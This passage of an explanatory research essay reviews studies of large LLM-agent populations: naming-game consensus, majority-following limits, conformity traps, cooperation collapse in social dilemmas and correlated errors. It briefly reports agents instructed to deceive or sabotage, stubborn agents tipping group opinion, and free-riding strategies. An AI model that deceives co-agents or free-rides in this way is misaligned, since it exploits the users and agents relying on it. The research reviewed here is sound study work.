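Chance matters less in all of these cases as the population grows, but a large population may either reach agreement or remain divided, even if small populations agree every time. The mean-field equation can predict which will happen, provided that the choice probabilities are accurate and the real population mixes as freely as the simulated one.

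### Fixed partners, longer word lists and mixed models

Agents in deployed systems often work with the same few partners. To test how this affects the results, Passaro and colleagues placed 1,000 to 100,000 simulated agents on networks, using the same four models and eleven word pairs. The same word won most runs on every network in 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair, excluding two Llama pairs that never settle. This is good evidence that, in most cases, the original results do not depend on agents mixing freely.

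The two exceptions both involved GPT-4o. For "she" and "he", populations in which anyone could meet anyone settled on "she" in 95% of runs at 1,000 agents and in every run at larger sizes. When each agent had only four fixed partners, "he" won instead:

| Agents (N) | "She" wins, free mixing | "He" wins, four fixed partners |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

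Adding agents made the outcome more certain both when agents mixed freely and when they interacted over a sparse network, but the two outcomes were opposite. Someone who used results from freely mixing agents to predict what would happen in a sparse network would become more confident in the wrong answer as the number of agents increased.

Fixed partners can also restore agreement. When each agent had four fixed partners, Llama populations choosing between "old" and "young" agreed in every run, at every size up to 100,000. Agreement disappeared when Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the partners before each meeting, so it depended on agents meeting the same neighbours repeatedly. Fixed partners did not bring the same improvement for "less" and "more", where only a tenth of runs agreed at 1,000 agents and none did at larger sizes. These results all come from simulations that use stored probabilities.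 *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) used live models, but only in networks of 16 agents.

The restriction to two words is harder to remove. With two words, a researcher can record the model's response to each of the 1,365 possible memories. With ten words, each encounter has 100 possible results instead of four, so there are about ten billion possible memories. The 2025 study shows that 24 live agents can agree on one of ten letters, but it does not give a determinism threshold for ten letters.

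Longer word lists may also change how agreement time grows. In the classic naming game, agents can invent new words and remember several until a successful exchange, after which they keep only the word that worked. The number of meetings needed for agreement grows as N^(3/2), so going from 100 agents to 10,000 takes ten times as many meetings per agent, or ten times as many rounds. With two words, Flint and colleagues found that the typical number of rounds grew only with the logarithm of N before levelling off.

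*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the classic game with 50 to 150 agents and a pool of 10,000 words, in which a language model decided whether the listener accepted each word. The growth rate changed with the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, and exceeded the classic rate for the noisiest model. Raising the temperature slowed agreement with Llama 3.1 8B but sped it up with Phi-3. A threefold range of population sizes is narrow for estimating a growth rate, but the result is a reason not to assume that the classic formula applies to a new model.

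Every population in the 2026 study also used a single model. Two of the four models chose "her" and two chose "his", and these results don't show what a population of mixed models would choose. The mean-field approach could represent such a population by giving each model its own choice probabilities.

Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" more narrowly than most AI safety research does, to mean a mismatch between what individual agents initially prefer and what the population settles on. The term does not refer to a departure from human values, and they take no position on which words a population ought to choose. A Llama population that switches from "straight" to "gay" is misaligned in this sense, but so is a neutral population that settles on a harmless letter too often. The experiments support the general point that a group can settle on an outcome that tests of its individual members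 would not predict. Flint and colleagues did not test whether harmful behaviour such as collusion or deception also becomes more predictable in larger populations.

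## Why some groups stop reaching agreement as they grow

In the consensus experiment by De Marzo and colleagues, each agent reads a list of everyone else's opinions before choosing again. The prompt doesn't ask agents to agree with anyone or to follow the majority. Groups above a certain size stop agreeing. The final version of the paper appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

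### How strongly agents follow a majority

Let m be the share of agents choosing the first option minus the share choosing the second. It runs from −1 to 1, and a 60:40 split gives m = 0.2. De Marzo and colleagues measured how often a model chooses the first option at different values of m, and found that the probability closely follows

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, so P rises from near 0 to near 1 as the first option gains support. The majority force, β, sets how steep the rise is. The formula gives these probabilities of choosing the leading option:

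| Group's current split | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60:40 | 55% | 60% | 69% | 77% |
| 80:20 | 65% | 77% | 92% | 97% |
| 100:0 | 73% | 88% | 98.2% | 99.8% |

The 60:40 row shows why β = 1 is a threshold. When 60% of the group holds the leading option, an agent with β = 1 picks it 60% of the time, so a small lead stays the same size. With β = 2, the agent picks it 69% of the time, and the lead grows as agents update. With β = 0.5, the lead shrinks back towards an even split.

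Of the ten models, only GPT-3.5 Turbo did not fit the curve. When the group was close to evenly split, it sometimes tended to disagree with the majority.

### Why unanimity takes a stronger pull

A majority force above 1 produces a lasting majority but may not produce full agreement. With β = 2, an agent that sees a unanimous group still picks the other option about 2% of the time. A group of 50 therefore typically has about one dissenter, and often has none. A group of 1,000 typically has about 20, and they would all have to rejoin the majority at the same time for the group to agree fully. The average wait for that grows exponentially with N.

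The same reasoning gives a formula. An agent departs from a unanimous group with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)), which is close to e^(−2β) unless β is small. The expected number of dissenters is then N × e^(−2β), and it equals one when

β = (ln N)/2.

De Marzo and colleagues derive this threshold with a longer argument, starting from an equation for how the average opinion fluctuates around its resting value. For 50 agents, full agreement needs a majority force of about 1.96, which is half of ln 50. For 1,000 agents it needs 3.45, and for a million it would need 6.9.

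A large group stays split when β is below 1. When β is between 1 and (ln N)/2, most agents share an opinion but some always disagree. When β is above (ln N)/2, the group agrees quickly.

A group can outgrow full agreement even if its agents follow the majority as strongly as before, because the majority force needed for full agreement rises with group size. If β stayed at 3 whatever the size of the group, the consensus limit would be e⁶, or about 400 agents. In most of the models that De Marzo and colleagues tested, β also fell as the list of opinions got longer, which lowers the limit to the size at which the falling β meets the rising threshold.

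The threshold depends heavily on how often an agent breaks with a unanimous group, which is hard to measure. Among 1,000 agents, the difference between once in 1,000 choices and once in 10,000 matters, but a few hundred test queries are too few to distinguish the two rates. The estimate therefore relies on the fitted curve being right at its very end, where there is little data.

### Limits for models from 2023 and 2024

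The estimated limit was 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o, and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no limit up to 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. ScienceAlert, reporting on the published paper, says GPT-4 Turbo's true limit may be above 1,000.

These limits come from fitted values of β, but the time groups took to agree provides a separate check for two of the models. For Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, this time rose slowly with group size at first, then very steeply as groups approached their estimated limits.

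Models that did better on benchmarks tended to have stronger majority forces. Across the ten models, the correlation between β at N = 50 and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, was 0.76. De Marzo and colleagues considered whether the real cause was the amount of text a model can take in at once, but the correlation between that amount and β was weaker (0.49) and not statistically significant. The consensus limit rose roughly exponentially with MMLU score and with five other measures of ability.

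I would not want anyone to extend that trend very far.

MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so an exponential trend in MMLU cannot be extrapolated far. Only a few of the ten models had a limit low enough to measure, and all ten were released between mid-2023 and mid-2024, which makes them several generations old.

The group size at which Llama 3 70B stops reaching agreement also depends partly on the prompt. De Marzo and colleagues tried five wordings of the instructions. Under two of them, Llama 3 70B responded very differently, and the tanh curve did not fit its responses well. GPT-4 Turbo responded in much the same way to all five.

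### Can the agents read the list?

One possible reason the majority force falls is that models miscount long lists. De Marzo and colleagues tested this by giving the models a sequence of letters and asking which letter was more frequent. In the harder version, one letter made up between 40% and 60% of the sequence. With 501 letters, GPT-4o answered correctly 76% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 80%.

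GPT-4o's 76% success rate at counting is quite good for such close splits. If its errors followed the tanh curve, that rate would correspond to a majority force of about 6.5, roughly twice what 501 agents need for full agreement. GPT-3.5 Turbo could count just as well, but showed no measurable majority force when the prompt presented the letters as other people's opinions. De Marzo and colleagues concluded that the social framing of the question matters, and that poor counting alone cannot explain the limits on group size.

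Itkin concluded in July 2026 that the consensus limit instead comes from the step of turning a long list into a count. Itkin measured β again with the original prompt on six models. As the list grew, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B followed weak majorities less reliably but still followed strong ones reliably. When Itkin added one sentence to GPT-4o's prompt giving the number of agents on each side, the decline disappeared, and β stayed at the top of the measurable range at every size.

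The extra sentence also made the prompt longer, which could itself have affected the result. As a check, Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, without asking it to adopt one, and again found no decline with group size. Itkin counts this as support for the list-reading explanation, but it seems to point at least partly the other way, because a model that can identify the more common opinion in a long list can read the list.

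A simple explanation consistent with both studies is that some models can count when asked to, but do not reliably count when asked for their opinion. Giving them the tally removes the need to count. If this is right, the limit on group size depends on how the system presents opinions to its agents as well as on the model, and a designer could raise it by adding one line of text with the tally.

Newer models seem less affected by group size. Itkin found no decline in DeepSeek, or in Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, two reasoning models that counted perfectly. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, the May 2026 follow-up by De Marzo and four colleagues, reports that β stayed level or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini. The weakening De Marzo and colleagues saw in 2024 is therefore not a general property of language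 models.

### Why the two sets of limits differ

| Model | De Marzo and colleagues | Itkin |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | about 30 (Llama 3) | about 1,600 (Llama 3.3) |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | about 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | about 1,600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | none found up to 1,000 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | not tested | none |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 | not tested | none |

Part of the gap comes from how the limit is defined. Itkin places it where β falls to 1, the point at which even a lasting majority disappears, while De Marzo and colleagues place it where β falls to (ln N)/2, the point at which full agreement becomes impractical. An earlier draft of their study also used β = 1 and gave limits of about 50 for Llama 3 70B and 150 for GPT-4o. Changing the definition roughly halved both limits, but it doesn't explain the sixfold difference between 150 and 900 for GPT-4o.

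Itkin acknowledges that the method overestimates β in small groups and does not claim that the absolute values match. The two studies also used different versions of Llama.

The definition matters most for DeepSeek, whose β stayed at about 1.9 at every size. Itkin reports no limit because that is above 1, but 1.9 equals (ln N)/2 at about 45 agents. In a group of 1,000, the formula predicts that about 97% of DeepSeek agents would share an opinion and about 27 would disagree at any moment. That is enough agreement for choosing a default file format, but not for a task that fails if any agent uses a different one.

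The figure of 45 may be too low, because the tanh curve may be wrong for large majorities. Itkin reports that agents always followed a three-to-one majority, however long the list was. With β = 1, the curve gives a probability of only 73%. Agents like these would have trouble agreeing only while the group was almost evenly split, which is how De Marzo and colleagues started every run. A large group that began with a clear majority might agree without difficulty.

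### Why the naming game points the other way

In the naming game of Flint and colleagues, each agent sees the same amount of information however large the population is, so its choice probabilities don't change as the population grows. In the consensus experiment, the list each agent sees gets longer as the group grows, and this changes how some models respond. Agents running on one of these models therefore behave differently in a large group than in a small one.

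The experiments also measure different outcomes. Flint and colleagues measure which word wins, and the models' responses usually favour one of the two. In the consensus experiment, De Marzo and colleagues measure only whether everyone agrees, and the random label swaps leave no favoured option for a larger group to become more certain about.

Chance has less effect in larger groups in both experiments. In the naming game, this makes the favoured word more certain to win, but in the consensus experiment it means that chance no longer brings the last few dissenters into agreement. The Llama populations that never settled on "old" or "young" failed for much the same reason, so a short, fixed view does not guarantee agreement either.

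If each of 10,000 agents sees a random sample of 50 opinions instead of the full list, β should stay near its value for a list of 50. Full agreement among all 10,000 would still require a majority force of 4.6, because sampling does not reduce the number of agents who might dissent.

### When a group gets stuck on an opinion

Agents that follow the majority strongly can agree in large groups, but they can also hold each other to an opinion that they would not otherwise choose. The May 2026 follow-up studies this with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political. Because models have preferences on such questions, the formula gains a second number, the bias h:

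P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

The bias works like extra votes for the preferred opinion. With h = 0.2, an agent that sees an even split responds as if it had seen 60:40.

When β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent facing an even split chooses its preferred opinion 69% of the time, so a large group that starts evenly divided will settle on that opinion. But if more than about 72% of the group starts with the other opinion, the formula predicts that the majority's influence will outweigh the agents' preference. Support for the disfavoured opinion then moves to about 94% and stays there for a very long time.

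When groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", the outcome depended on the starting split. From an even start, they always moved towards gender self-identification. When 90% started with biological sex classification, virtually every run ended with it, and somewhat smaller initial majorities led to different outcomes in different runs. When the choice was between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the bias was too strong for the starting split to change the outcome, and every run ended with renewable energy.

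For each value of β there is a maximum bias that a majority can override. It is about 0.27 at β = 2 and about 0.43 at β = 3, so agents that conform more can get stuck on opinions they disfavour more strongly. The bias was small enough for a majority to override in more than 60% of opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and his co-authors tested this boundary by starting groups with 95% support for the disfavoured opinion, using 20 pairs per model and ten runs per pair. The boundary correctly separated the pairs where groups kept the disfavoured opinion from those where they returned to the preferred one.

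They also temporarily added stubborn agents, which never change their opinion. In the gender example, 35 stubborn agents pushed a group of 50 ordinary agents to the disfavoured opinion, and the group stayed there after the stubborn agents were removed. In an energy example, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. The point at which a group flips is its *tipping point*.

Physicists call this dependence on the past *hysteresis*. As the researchers gradually shifted the stubborn agents from one side to the other and back, the group flipped at different points in each direction. With the same stubborn agents present, the group could hold either opinion, depending on what had come before. The agents in this experiment have no memory, so the only record of the group's history is the list of current opinions that each agent reads.

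The paper's warning about "small numbers" of manipulative agents applies more to some opinion pairs than to others. For certain pairs, stubborn agents numbering less than 10% of the group were enough, but the 35 in the gender example made up 41% of everyone present. Still, agents respond to the opinions they see, so a minority that posts more often, or that a recommendation system promotes, could have the influence of a much larger one.

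Larger populations probably make this kind of trap worse. In the three models tested from 20 to 500 agents, the bias tended to weaken as the group grew, while the majority force held steady or rose. Larger groups also fluctuate less, so they are less likely to escape the trap by chance. A small test group drifting back to its preferred opinion is therefore weak evidence that a large one would.

Most of these opinion pairs have no correct answer, and "misaligned" here means only that a group holds the opinion its members lean against. Conformity can also affect answers to factual questions. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a companion study in which models judged simple images perfectly when alone, but began giving wrong answers when the prompt said that a group had chosen those answers.

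### Agents that are trying to agree

De Marzo told Dolan that goals or rewards should make coordination easier than in the bare consensus experiment. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave agents an explicit goal of agreeing, but agreement still became less common in larger groups.

The agents had to settle on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with a random number, and in every round it sent the others a proposal with a short justification. Agents then voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if at least two thirds voted to stop within 50 rounds and all the agents held the same number, which had to be one of the starting numbers.

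With no saboteurs, only 41.6% of runs succeeded. The success rate fell from 46.6% with 4 agents to 33.3% with 16. Most failed runs timed out, and few ended on a bad number.

The choice of model mattered much more than the size of the group. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The wording of the prompt also mattered. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 75.4% of runs when the prompt did not mention malicious agents and in 59.1% when it warned that there might be some. Both models are small, so these rates are weak evidence of how current frontier models would perform.

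When a test requires unanimity, some decline with group size is almost inevitable. If each agent independently ended on the common number with probability 0.95, all 4 would match 81% of the time and all 16 only 44% of the time. Real agents influence each other, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows how agreement can become rarer without any agent getting worse at the task. Reporting the share of agents that match, alongside the share of unanimous runs, would help distinguish this effect from a decline in the agents' performance.

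*AgentsNet* (2025) found a steeper decline when agents could exchange messages only with their neighbours on a network. Gemini 2.0 Flash's performance fell steadily between 20 and 100 agents, to nearly zero on all five tasks, including reaching consensus. The agents had few rounds to finish each task. A group whose two most distant agents were four links apart had nine rounds, whereas naming-game populations had up to 1,000. Fixed partners and a limited view can support agreement, as they did in some naming-game simulations, but only if the agents have enough time.

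*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) traces failures in a similar number game to the way agents update their proposals. The experiments combined 15 cooperative agents, running on the very small model Llama 3.2 3B, with up to nine malicious ones. A classic theorem guarantees that some procedure can reach agreement if fewer than a third of all agents are malicious. The language-model agents often failed to agree even when the malicious share was well below that limit.

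Anand and Pappas then removed the highest and lowest proposals before each agent saw the list. With four malicious agents, removing the six highest and six lowest proposals raised the number of successful runs from 2 in 10 to all 10. With no malicious agents, the number rose from 6 in 10 to all 10. The malicious agents had instructions to propose extreme numbers, which this method removes automatically, so malicious agents that made less extreme proposals might do more damage.

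Trimming helps even without saboteurs because it leaves the agents only a few similar proposals to choose from. Removing 12 proposals from a group of 15 leaves two or three, all near the middle, so an agent that picks one of them will be close to everyone else. Itkin's tally similarly replaced a long list with the information that mattered. Both changes altered only what the model read, so a consensus limit measured with raw lists may be far too low for a system that summarises them.

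## Why cooperation can collapse in larger groups

The agents in the bare consensus experiment had nothing to lose by agreeing, but agents that act for different users often do. If many AI assistants share an online service that slows down under heavy use, each one serves its own user best by using it heavily, but if they all do, everyone waits longer. Game theorists call this a *social dilemma*. Richard Willis and three co-authors give a similar example in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. In their simulations, cooperation partly survived in groups of 4 and almost disappeared in groups of 64.

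### Three games in which free-riding pays

In the *public goods game*, every agent has one unit per round and either keeps or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and divides the result equally among all n agents, including those that contributed nothing. Each agent gets 2 units if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does.

In the *collective risk game*, a contribution also costs 1 unit, but it helps only if at least half the group contributes. Every agent then receives 2 units, and a free-rider ends up with 3 because it keeps the unit it didn't contribute.

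In the *common resource game*, agents harvest a shared stock that starts at 4 units per agent. A restrained agent takes half of its equal share, and a greedy one takes all of it. If everyone is restrained, each harvests 2 units and the stock regrows completely before the next round. If everyone is greedy, each gets 4 units in the first round and nothing after that.

With a multiplier of 2, contributing one unit to the public good returns 2/n units to the contributor, which is 0.5 in a group of 4 and 0.031 in a group of 64. The reward for cooperating shrinks in the other two games as well:

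| Game | Cost of cooperating once | Return in a group of 4 | Return in a group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 1 | 0.5 | 0.031 |
| Collective risk | 1 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Common resource | 2 | 0.70 | 0.03 |

The collective risk figures assume that each of the other agents contributes with probability one half. One contribution then decides the outcome 37.5% of the time in a group of 4 and 10% of the time in a group of 64. The common resource figures assume that everyone else shows restraint. They measure the harvest an agent loses while the stock recovers after it takes one full share.

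Every return in the table is smaller than the cost, so an individual earns more by free-riding even in groups of 4. Something besides the individual reward must therefore explain why small groups do better.

Cooperation can collapse in larger groups partly because an agent has to lead more others to contribute before it gains from contributing itself. The games last 20 rounds, and agents can react to what others did in earlier rounds. If one agent's contribution leads x others to contribute as well, the agent gets back (1 + x) × 2/n units, where n is the group size. This exceeds the one unit it contributed only when x is greater than n/2 − 1, which means at least two others in a group of 4 and at least 32 in a group of 64.

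### Strategies that work at any group size

Willis and colleagues tested strategies that Claude, Gemini and GPT models wrote as code. In half the prompts, they asked for a collective strategy, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and in the other half for a selfish one, using words such as "opportunistic". They told the models that players were anonymous and could not communicate. After each round, a strategy receives only the number of other players who cooperated.

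A typical collective strategy from Gemini for the public goods game contributes as long as at least n/2 of the other agents in a group of n did so in the previous round. If fewer did, it stops, then has a 50% chance of starting again in each later round. In a group of 4, agents with this strategy tolerate one free-rider and retaliate against two. In a group of 64, they tolerate 31, so a single agent that stops contributing is unlikely to trigger retaliation.

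The models wrote each strategy once, for any number of players, and the same code played at every group size, which makes the results easier to compare. But no model designed a strategy specifically for 64 players, and a live agent that knew it was in a group that large might behave differently.

The first experiments used groups with fixed mixtures of selfish and collective strategies. In the collective risk game, groups with a selfish majority did worse as they grew. Chance alone could produce much of this decline. If each agent contributes with probability 0.3, a group of 4 gets the required half of its agents to contribute in 35% of rounds, while a group of 64 does so in less than 0.1%.

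Gemini's common-resource strategies did well in groups of 4 with any mix of selfish and collective strategies, even all selfish, but they failed in large groups. In groups of 64, all-collective Gemini strategies reached only 50% of the way from the lowest possible total harvest to the highest. All-collective groups of Claude or GPT strategies did well at every size.

The paper does not isolate the cause of Gemini's failure. The game's rules create a tipping point, because the stock shrinks towards zero if fewer than two thirds of agents show restraint round after round. If each agent shows restraint 60% of the time, a group of 4 has at least three restrained members in 48% of rounds, but a group of 64 exceeds two thirds in only about 15% of rounds. This chance variation may have helped Gemini's small groups, though it can hardly explain why they did well with every mixture.

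### What happens when users copy success

The largest effects appear once users can switch strategies. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with one of the three models and either a selfish or a collective instruction. In every generation, the simulation draws random groups until each user's agent has played four games. Each user then looks at one other user and may copy that user's model and instruction. The chance of copying rises with the difference in payoffs:

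P(copy) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × gap)).

The gap is the other user's payoff minus one's own, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, and s is the *selection strength*. With s = 1 and a gap of 0.1, a user copies 52.5% of the time. Users also occasionally switch at random, so no option disappears permanently. The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, across 100 runs. Welfare efficiency is the group's total payoff, scaled so that the lowest possible total is 0% and the highest is 100%.

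| Game | Welfare efficiency, groups of 4 | Welfare efficiency, groups of 64 | Collective instructions, groups of 4 | Collective instructions, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In the collective risk game, the simulated groups scored 23%, no better than the 24% that a group of 64 would score if nobody ever contributed. Contributing nothing does not earn the lowest possible score, which goes to a group that just misses the target and wastes its contributions.

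Selection strength changes the size of the collapse, though not its direction:

| Game and group size | s = 0.25 | s = 1 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 4 | 71% | 65% | 49% |
| Public goods, 64 | 19% | 4% | 1% |
| Collective risk, 4 | 67% | 57% | 56% |
| Collective risk, 64 | 26% | 23% | 24% |
| Common resource, 4 | 83% | 91% | 94% |
| Common resource, 64 | 24% | 15% | 8% |

Stronger selection improved welfare in small groups sharing a resource, even though it cut the share of collective instructions to 12%. Gemini's strategies labelled "selfish" made up 87% of the population, but they sustain the resource in groups of 4, so a strategy's label is a poor guide to its behavior.

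### Does selection between groups protect cooperation?

Willis and colleagues suggest that competition between groups probably keeps cooperation from collapsing in groups of 4. Biologists have long discussed this idea. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* (2016) explains that selfish individuals can do best within each group while groups with more altruists do better than other groups. Altruism spreads if the advantage between groups is stronger than the disadvantage within them.

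Selection between groups works only if the groups differ. If 40% of agents are cooperative, a random group of 4 has a 2.6% chance (0.4⁴) of being entirely cooperative, while a random group of 64 has a chance of about 3 in 10²⁶ (0.4⁶⁴). The share of cooperative agents typically varies by 24 percentage points between groups of 4 but by only 6 points between groups of 64, so large groups all perform about equally badly.

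This account seems incomplete. Because groups are drawn at random, selfish and cooperative agents have equally cooperative partners on average. In the 4-player public goods game, an agent that always contributes therefore earns half a unit less per round on average than one that never does, even counting the rounds when it lands in an all-cooperative group. Those groups can't make up the difference unless strategies also react to one another.

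In one of the paper's checks, agents played 16 games per generation instead of 4. This averages out much of the luck in which agents are grouped together, which should weaken selection between groups. Yet welfare efficiency in small groups fell only from 65% to 63% in the public goods game and from 91% to 90% in the common resource game. My best guess is that how agents react to each other matters more than lucky grouping, since one cooperative agent among four can change what the other three do.

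Small groups do not always reward cooperation. In the public goods game, 40% of users gave collective instructions, less than the roughly 50% expected if payoffs had no influence on copying. Imitation therefore worked against cooperation there too, but more slowly.

### Larger groups and larger populations

The simulated population had 512 users whether groups had 4 members or 64, so the experiment does not show what happens when the population grows. A million agents that interact four at a time may be closer to the 4-member case than to the 64-member case.

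In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) instead kept groups at six and changed the population size. In their version of the collective risk game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool misses its target of 120, a catastrophe may destroy everyone's savings. Five models played one another, and the researchers used the payoffs to simulate imitation in populations of 6 and 30.

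When six agents make up the whole population, they all share one outcome, and whoever contributes least earns most. Imitation favoured Qwen3-235B, which tends to contribute nothing in the last round. With a 90% risk of catastrophe, groups selected by imitation met the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for groups of randomly chosen models.

With 30 agents in random groups of six, agents could also copy members of more successful groups. Imitation now favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributes exactly its fair share, but only when the risk was moderate or high. A population of just seven or eight agents was enough for this switch, though the winning model could change when selection was weak. Still, a larger population helped cooperation here, while larger groups hurt it in the study by Willis and his co-authors.

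Results from two-player games are consistent with this explanation. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) also turned written strategies into code, but for a two-player game in a population of 12. Cooperative strategies were the most common winners in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt, and neutral strategies narrowly won the other two. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether population size or the selection method explains the contrast with the larger study. Group size, the number of players in each game, could also explain it. In a pair, an agent can withhold cooperation from only the partner that cheated, but in a larger group, withholding cooperation also hurts the cooperators.

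However, dividing a population into small groups does not always help cooperation. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (2022) describes simulations of a population of 120 individuals. Splitting them into groups helped cooperation when the benefit of cooperating was low, hurt it when the benefit was intermediate, and made no difference when it was high.

### When the benefit grows with the group

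The multiplier in the public goods game stayed at 2 for every group size. Shank, Kashima and colleagues (2015), in *Dilemma of Dilemmas*, point out that a researcher has to choose what to keep constant, because

multiplier = return per contributed unit × n.

If the multiplier is n/2 instead of 2, each contributed unit returns 0.5 to the contributor in a group of any size. An agent still gains half a unit per round by free-riding, but that gain no longer grows with the group. Even in a group of 64, an agent comes out ahead by contributing if doing so persuades just two others to contribute. Full cooperation in that group would give each agent 32 units per round instead of 2.

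In experiments with people, the effect of group size depends on what is held constant as the group grows. Barcelo and Capraro (2015), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, kept the individual return at 0.5. People gave an average of 3.9 out of 10 cents in groups of 4 and 6.9 cents in groups of 40. In a second game, the total benefit from each act of cooperation stayed at 30 cents, so each recipient's share shrank as the group grew. Cooperation fell from 41% in pairs to 26% in groups of 11. Shank and colleagues likewise found less cooperation in groups of five than in pairs when the multiplier was constant, but as much or more when the individual return was constant.

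Cooperation doesn't always decline in larger groups, even when the multiplier is fixed. *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* (Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues, 2019) compared groups of 100 and 1,000 people over 14 daily rounds with the same multiplier. The return on a contributed unit was ten times smaller in the larger group, yet average contributions were indistinguishable. In earlier experiments reviewed by Shank and colleagues, with groups of 2 to 501 people, most of the decline happened below about ten people. If AI agents followed a similar pattern, extrapolating from a comparison of groups of 4 and 64 would overstate the effect of going from 64 to 1,000. But the people in these experiments made their own decisions, whereas much of the collapse in the simulations came from agents copying whoever earned most.

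A system designer therefore needs to know how the benefit of cooperation changes with group size. A service with fixed capacity gives each agent a smaller share as more agents join, as with the fixed multiplier. A software fix that every agent can use, however, helps each agent as much in a large group as in a small one. Other benefits grow at first and then level off. *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II* (2015) proposes that groups of intermediate size may cooperate most in such cases.

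### Messages, reputation and contracts

The agents in the 512-user simulation could not talk, build reputations or make binding agreements. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such arrangements on six models in four social dilemmas. Without them, the models consistently defected. The most effective were contracts, in which players agree on payments that depend on their actions, and mediation, in which players can let a trusted third party act for them. With these in place, selection for high payoffs increased cooperation instead of destroying it. Repeated play helped less when agents kept changing partners, as they would in many large systems.

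The largest game in that study had only three players, so the remedies still need testing in larger groups. For example, a mediator might contribute on everyone's behalf only if every agent delegates its decision. This becomes less likely as the group grows. If each agent independently delegates with probability 0.95, all 64 agents in a group do so only 4% of the time. A mediator for a large group would need to tolerate some refusals without making it profitable to refuse.

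Messages can also help free-riders. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tested non-binding messages between agents running on the small model Gemma 3 12B. In a two-player game, messages made ordinary payoff-seeking agents about twice as likely to resume cooperation after both had defected. In a four-player game with a shared resource, one agent was instructed to deceive and the other three were benevolent. The deceptive agent earned 3.76 units per round without messages and 7.13 with them, while each benevolent agent's earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38. The group's total rose from 10.18 to 11.27, so someone measuring only total welfare would have concluded that messages helped.

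## How much independent judgement additional agents provide

Copies of one language model tend to get the same questions wrong, so adding more of them to a team may not improve its answers, even when they share a goal and gain nothing by free-riding. By the Condorcet jury theorem, a 1785 result about voting, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided that each voter is right more often than not and the voters' mistakes are independent. The theorem doesn't apply to copies of one model because their mistakes aren't independent.

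### Why copies make the same mistakes

Copies of a model can make correlated errors even when they don't communicate. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) traces the correlation to differences in difficulty between questions.

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions. On 70% of them it is right with probability 0.9, and on the other 30% with probability 0.2, so its overall accuracy is 69%. Two unrelated agents with that accuracy would both be right on 47.6% of questions, but two copies of this model are both right on 57.9%. If p_k is the chance of a right answer to question k and p̄ is the average of these chances, the correlation between two copies is

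ρ = Var(p_k) / [p̄(1 − p̄)] = 0.103 / 0.214 = 0.48.

A vote among many copies of a model picks the answer the model gives most often. A thousand copies would get nearly all of the easier 70% of questions right and nearly all of the harder 30% wrong, so voting would raise accuracy only from a single copy's 69% to 70%.

Fortuna and Bertalanič found this pattern in 13 small open models. On a set of school maths problems, a single agent was right 34.3% of the time. At least one of 30 agents was right on 54.4% of the problems, but voting was barely more accurate than a single agent. On rough numerical estimates, about 87% of the squared error came from biases that all copies of a model shared, so averaging reduced the error by only about 6%.

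Extra copies are therefore more useful when there is a way other than voting to identify the right answer, such as running tests on a computer program.

### Effective team size

*Effective team size* is the number of independent agents that would carry as much information as the correlated agents actually present. To derive it, score each agent 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If agents are right with probability p, each score has variance p(1 − p), and the average of N independent scores has variance p(1 − p)/N. When every pair of agents has correlation ρ, the shared errors increase this to

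variance = [p(1 − p)/N] × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

Setting this equal to the variance for N_eff independent agents gives

N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

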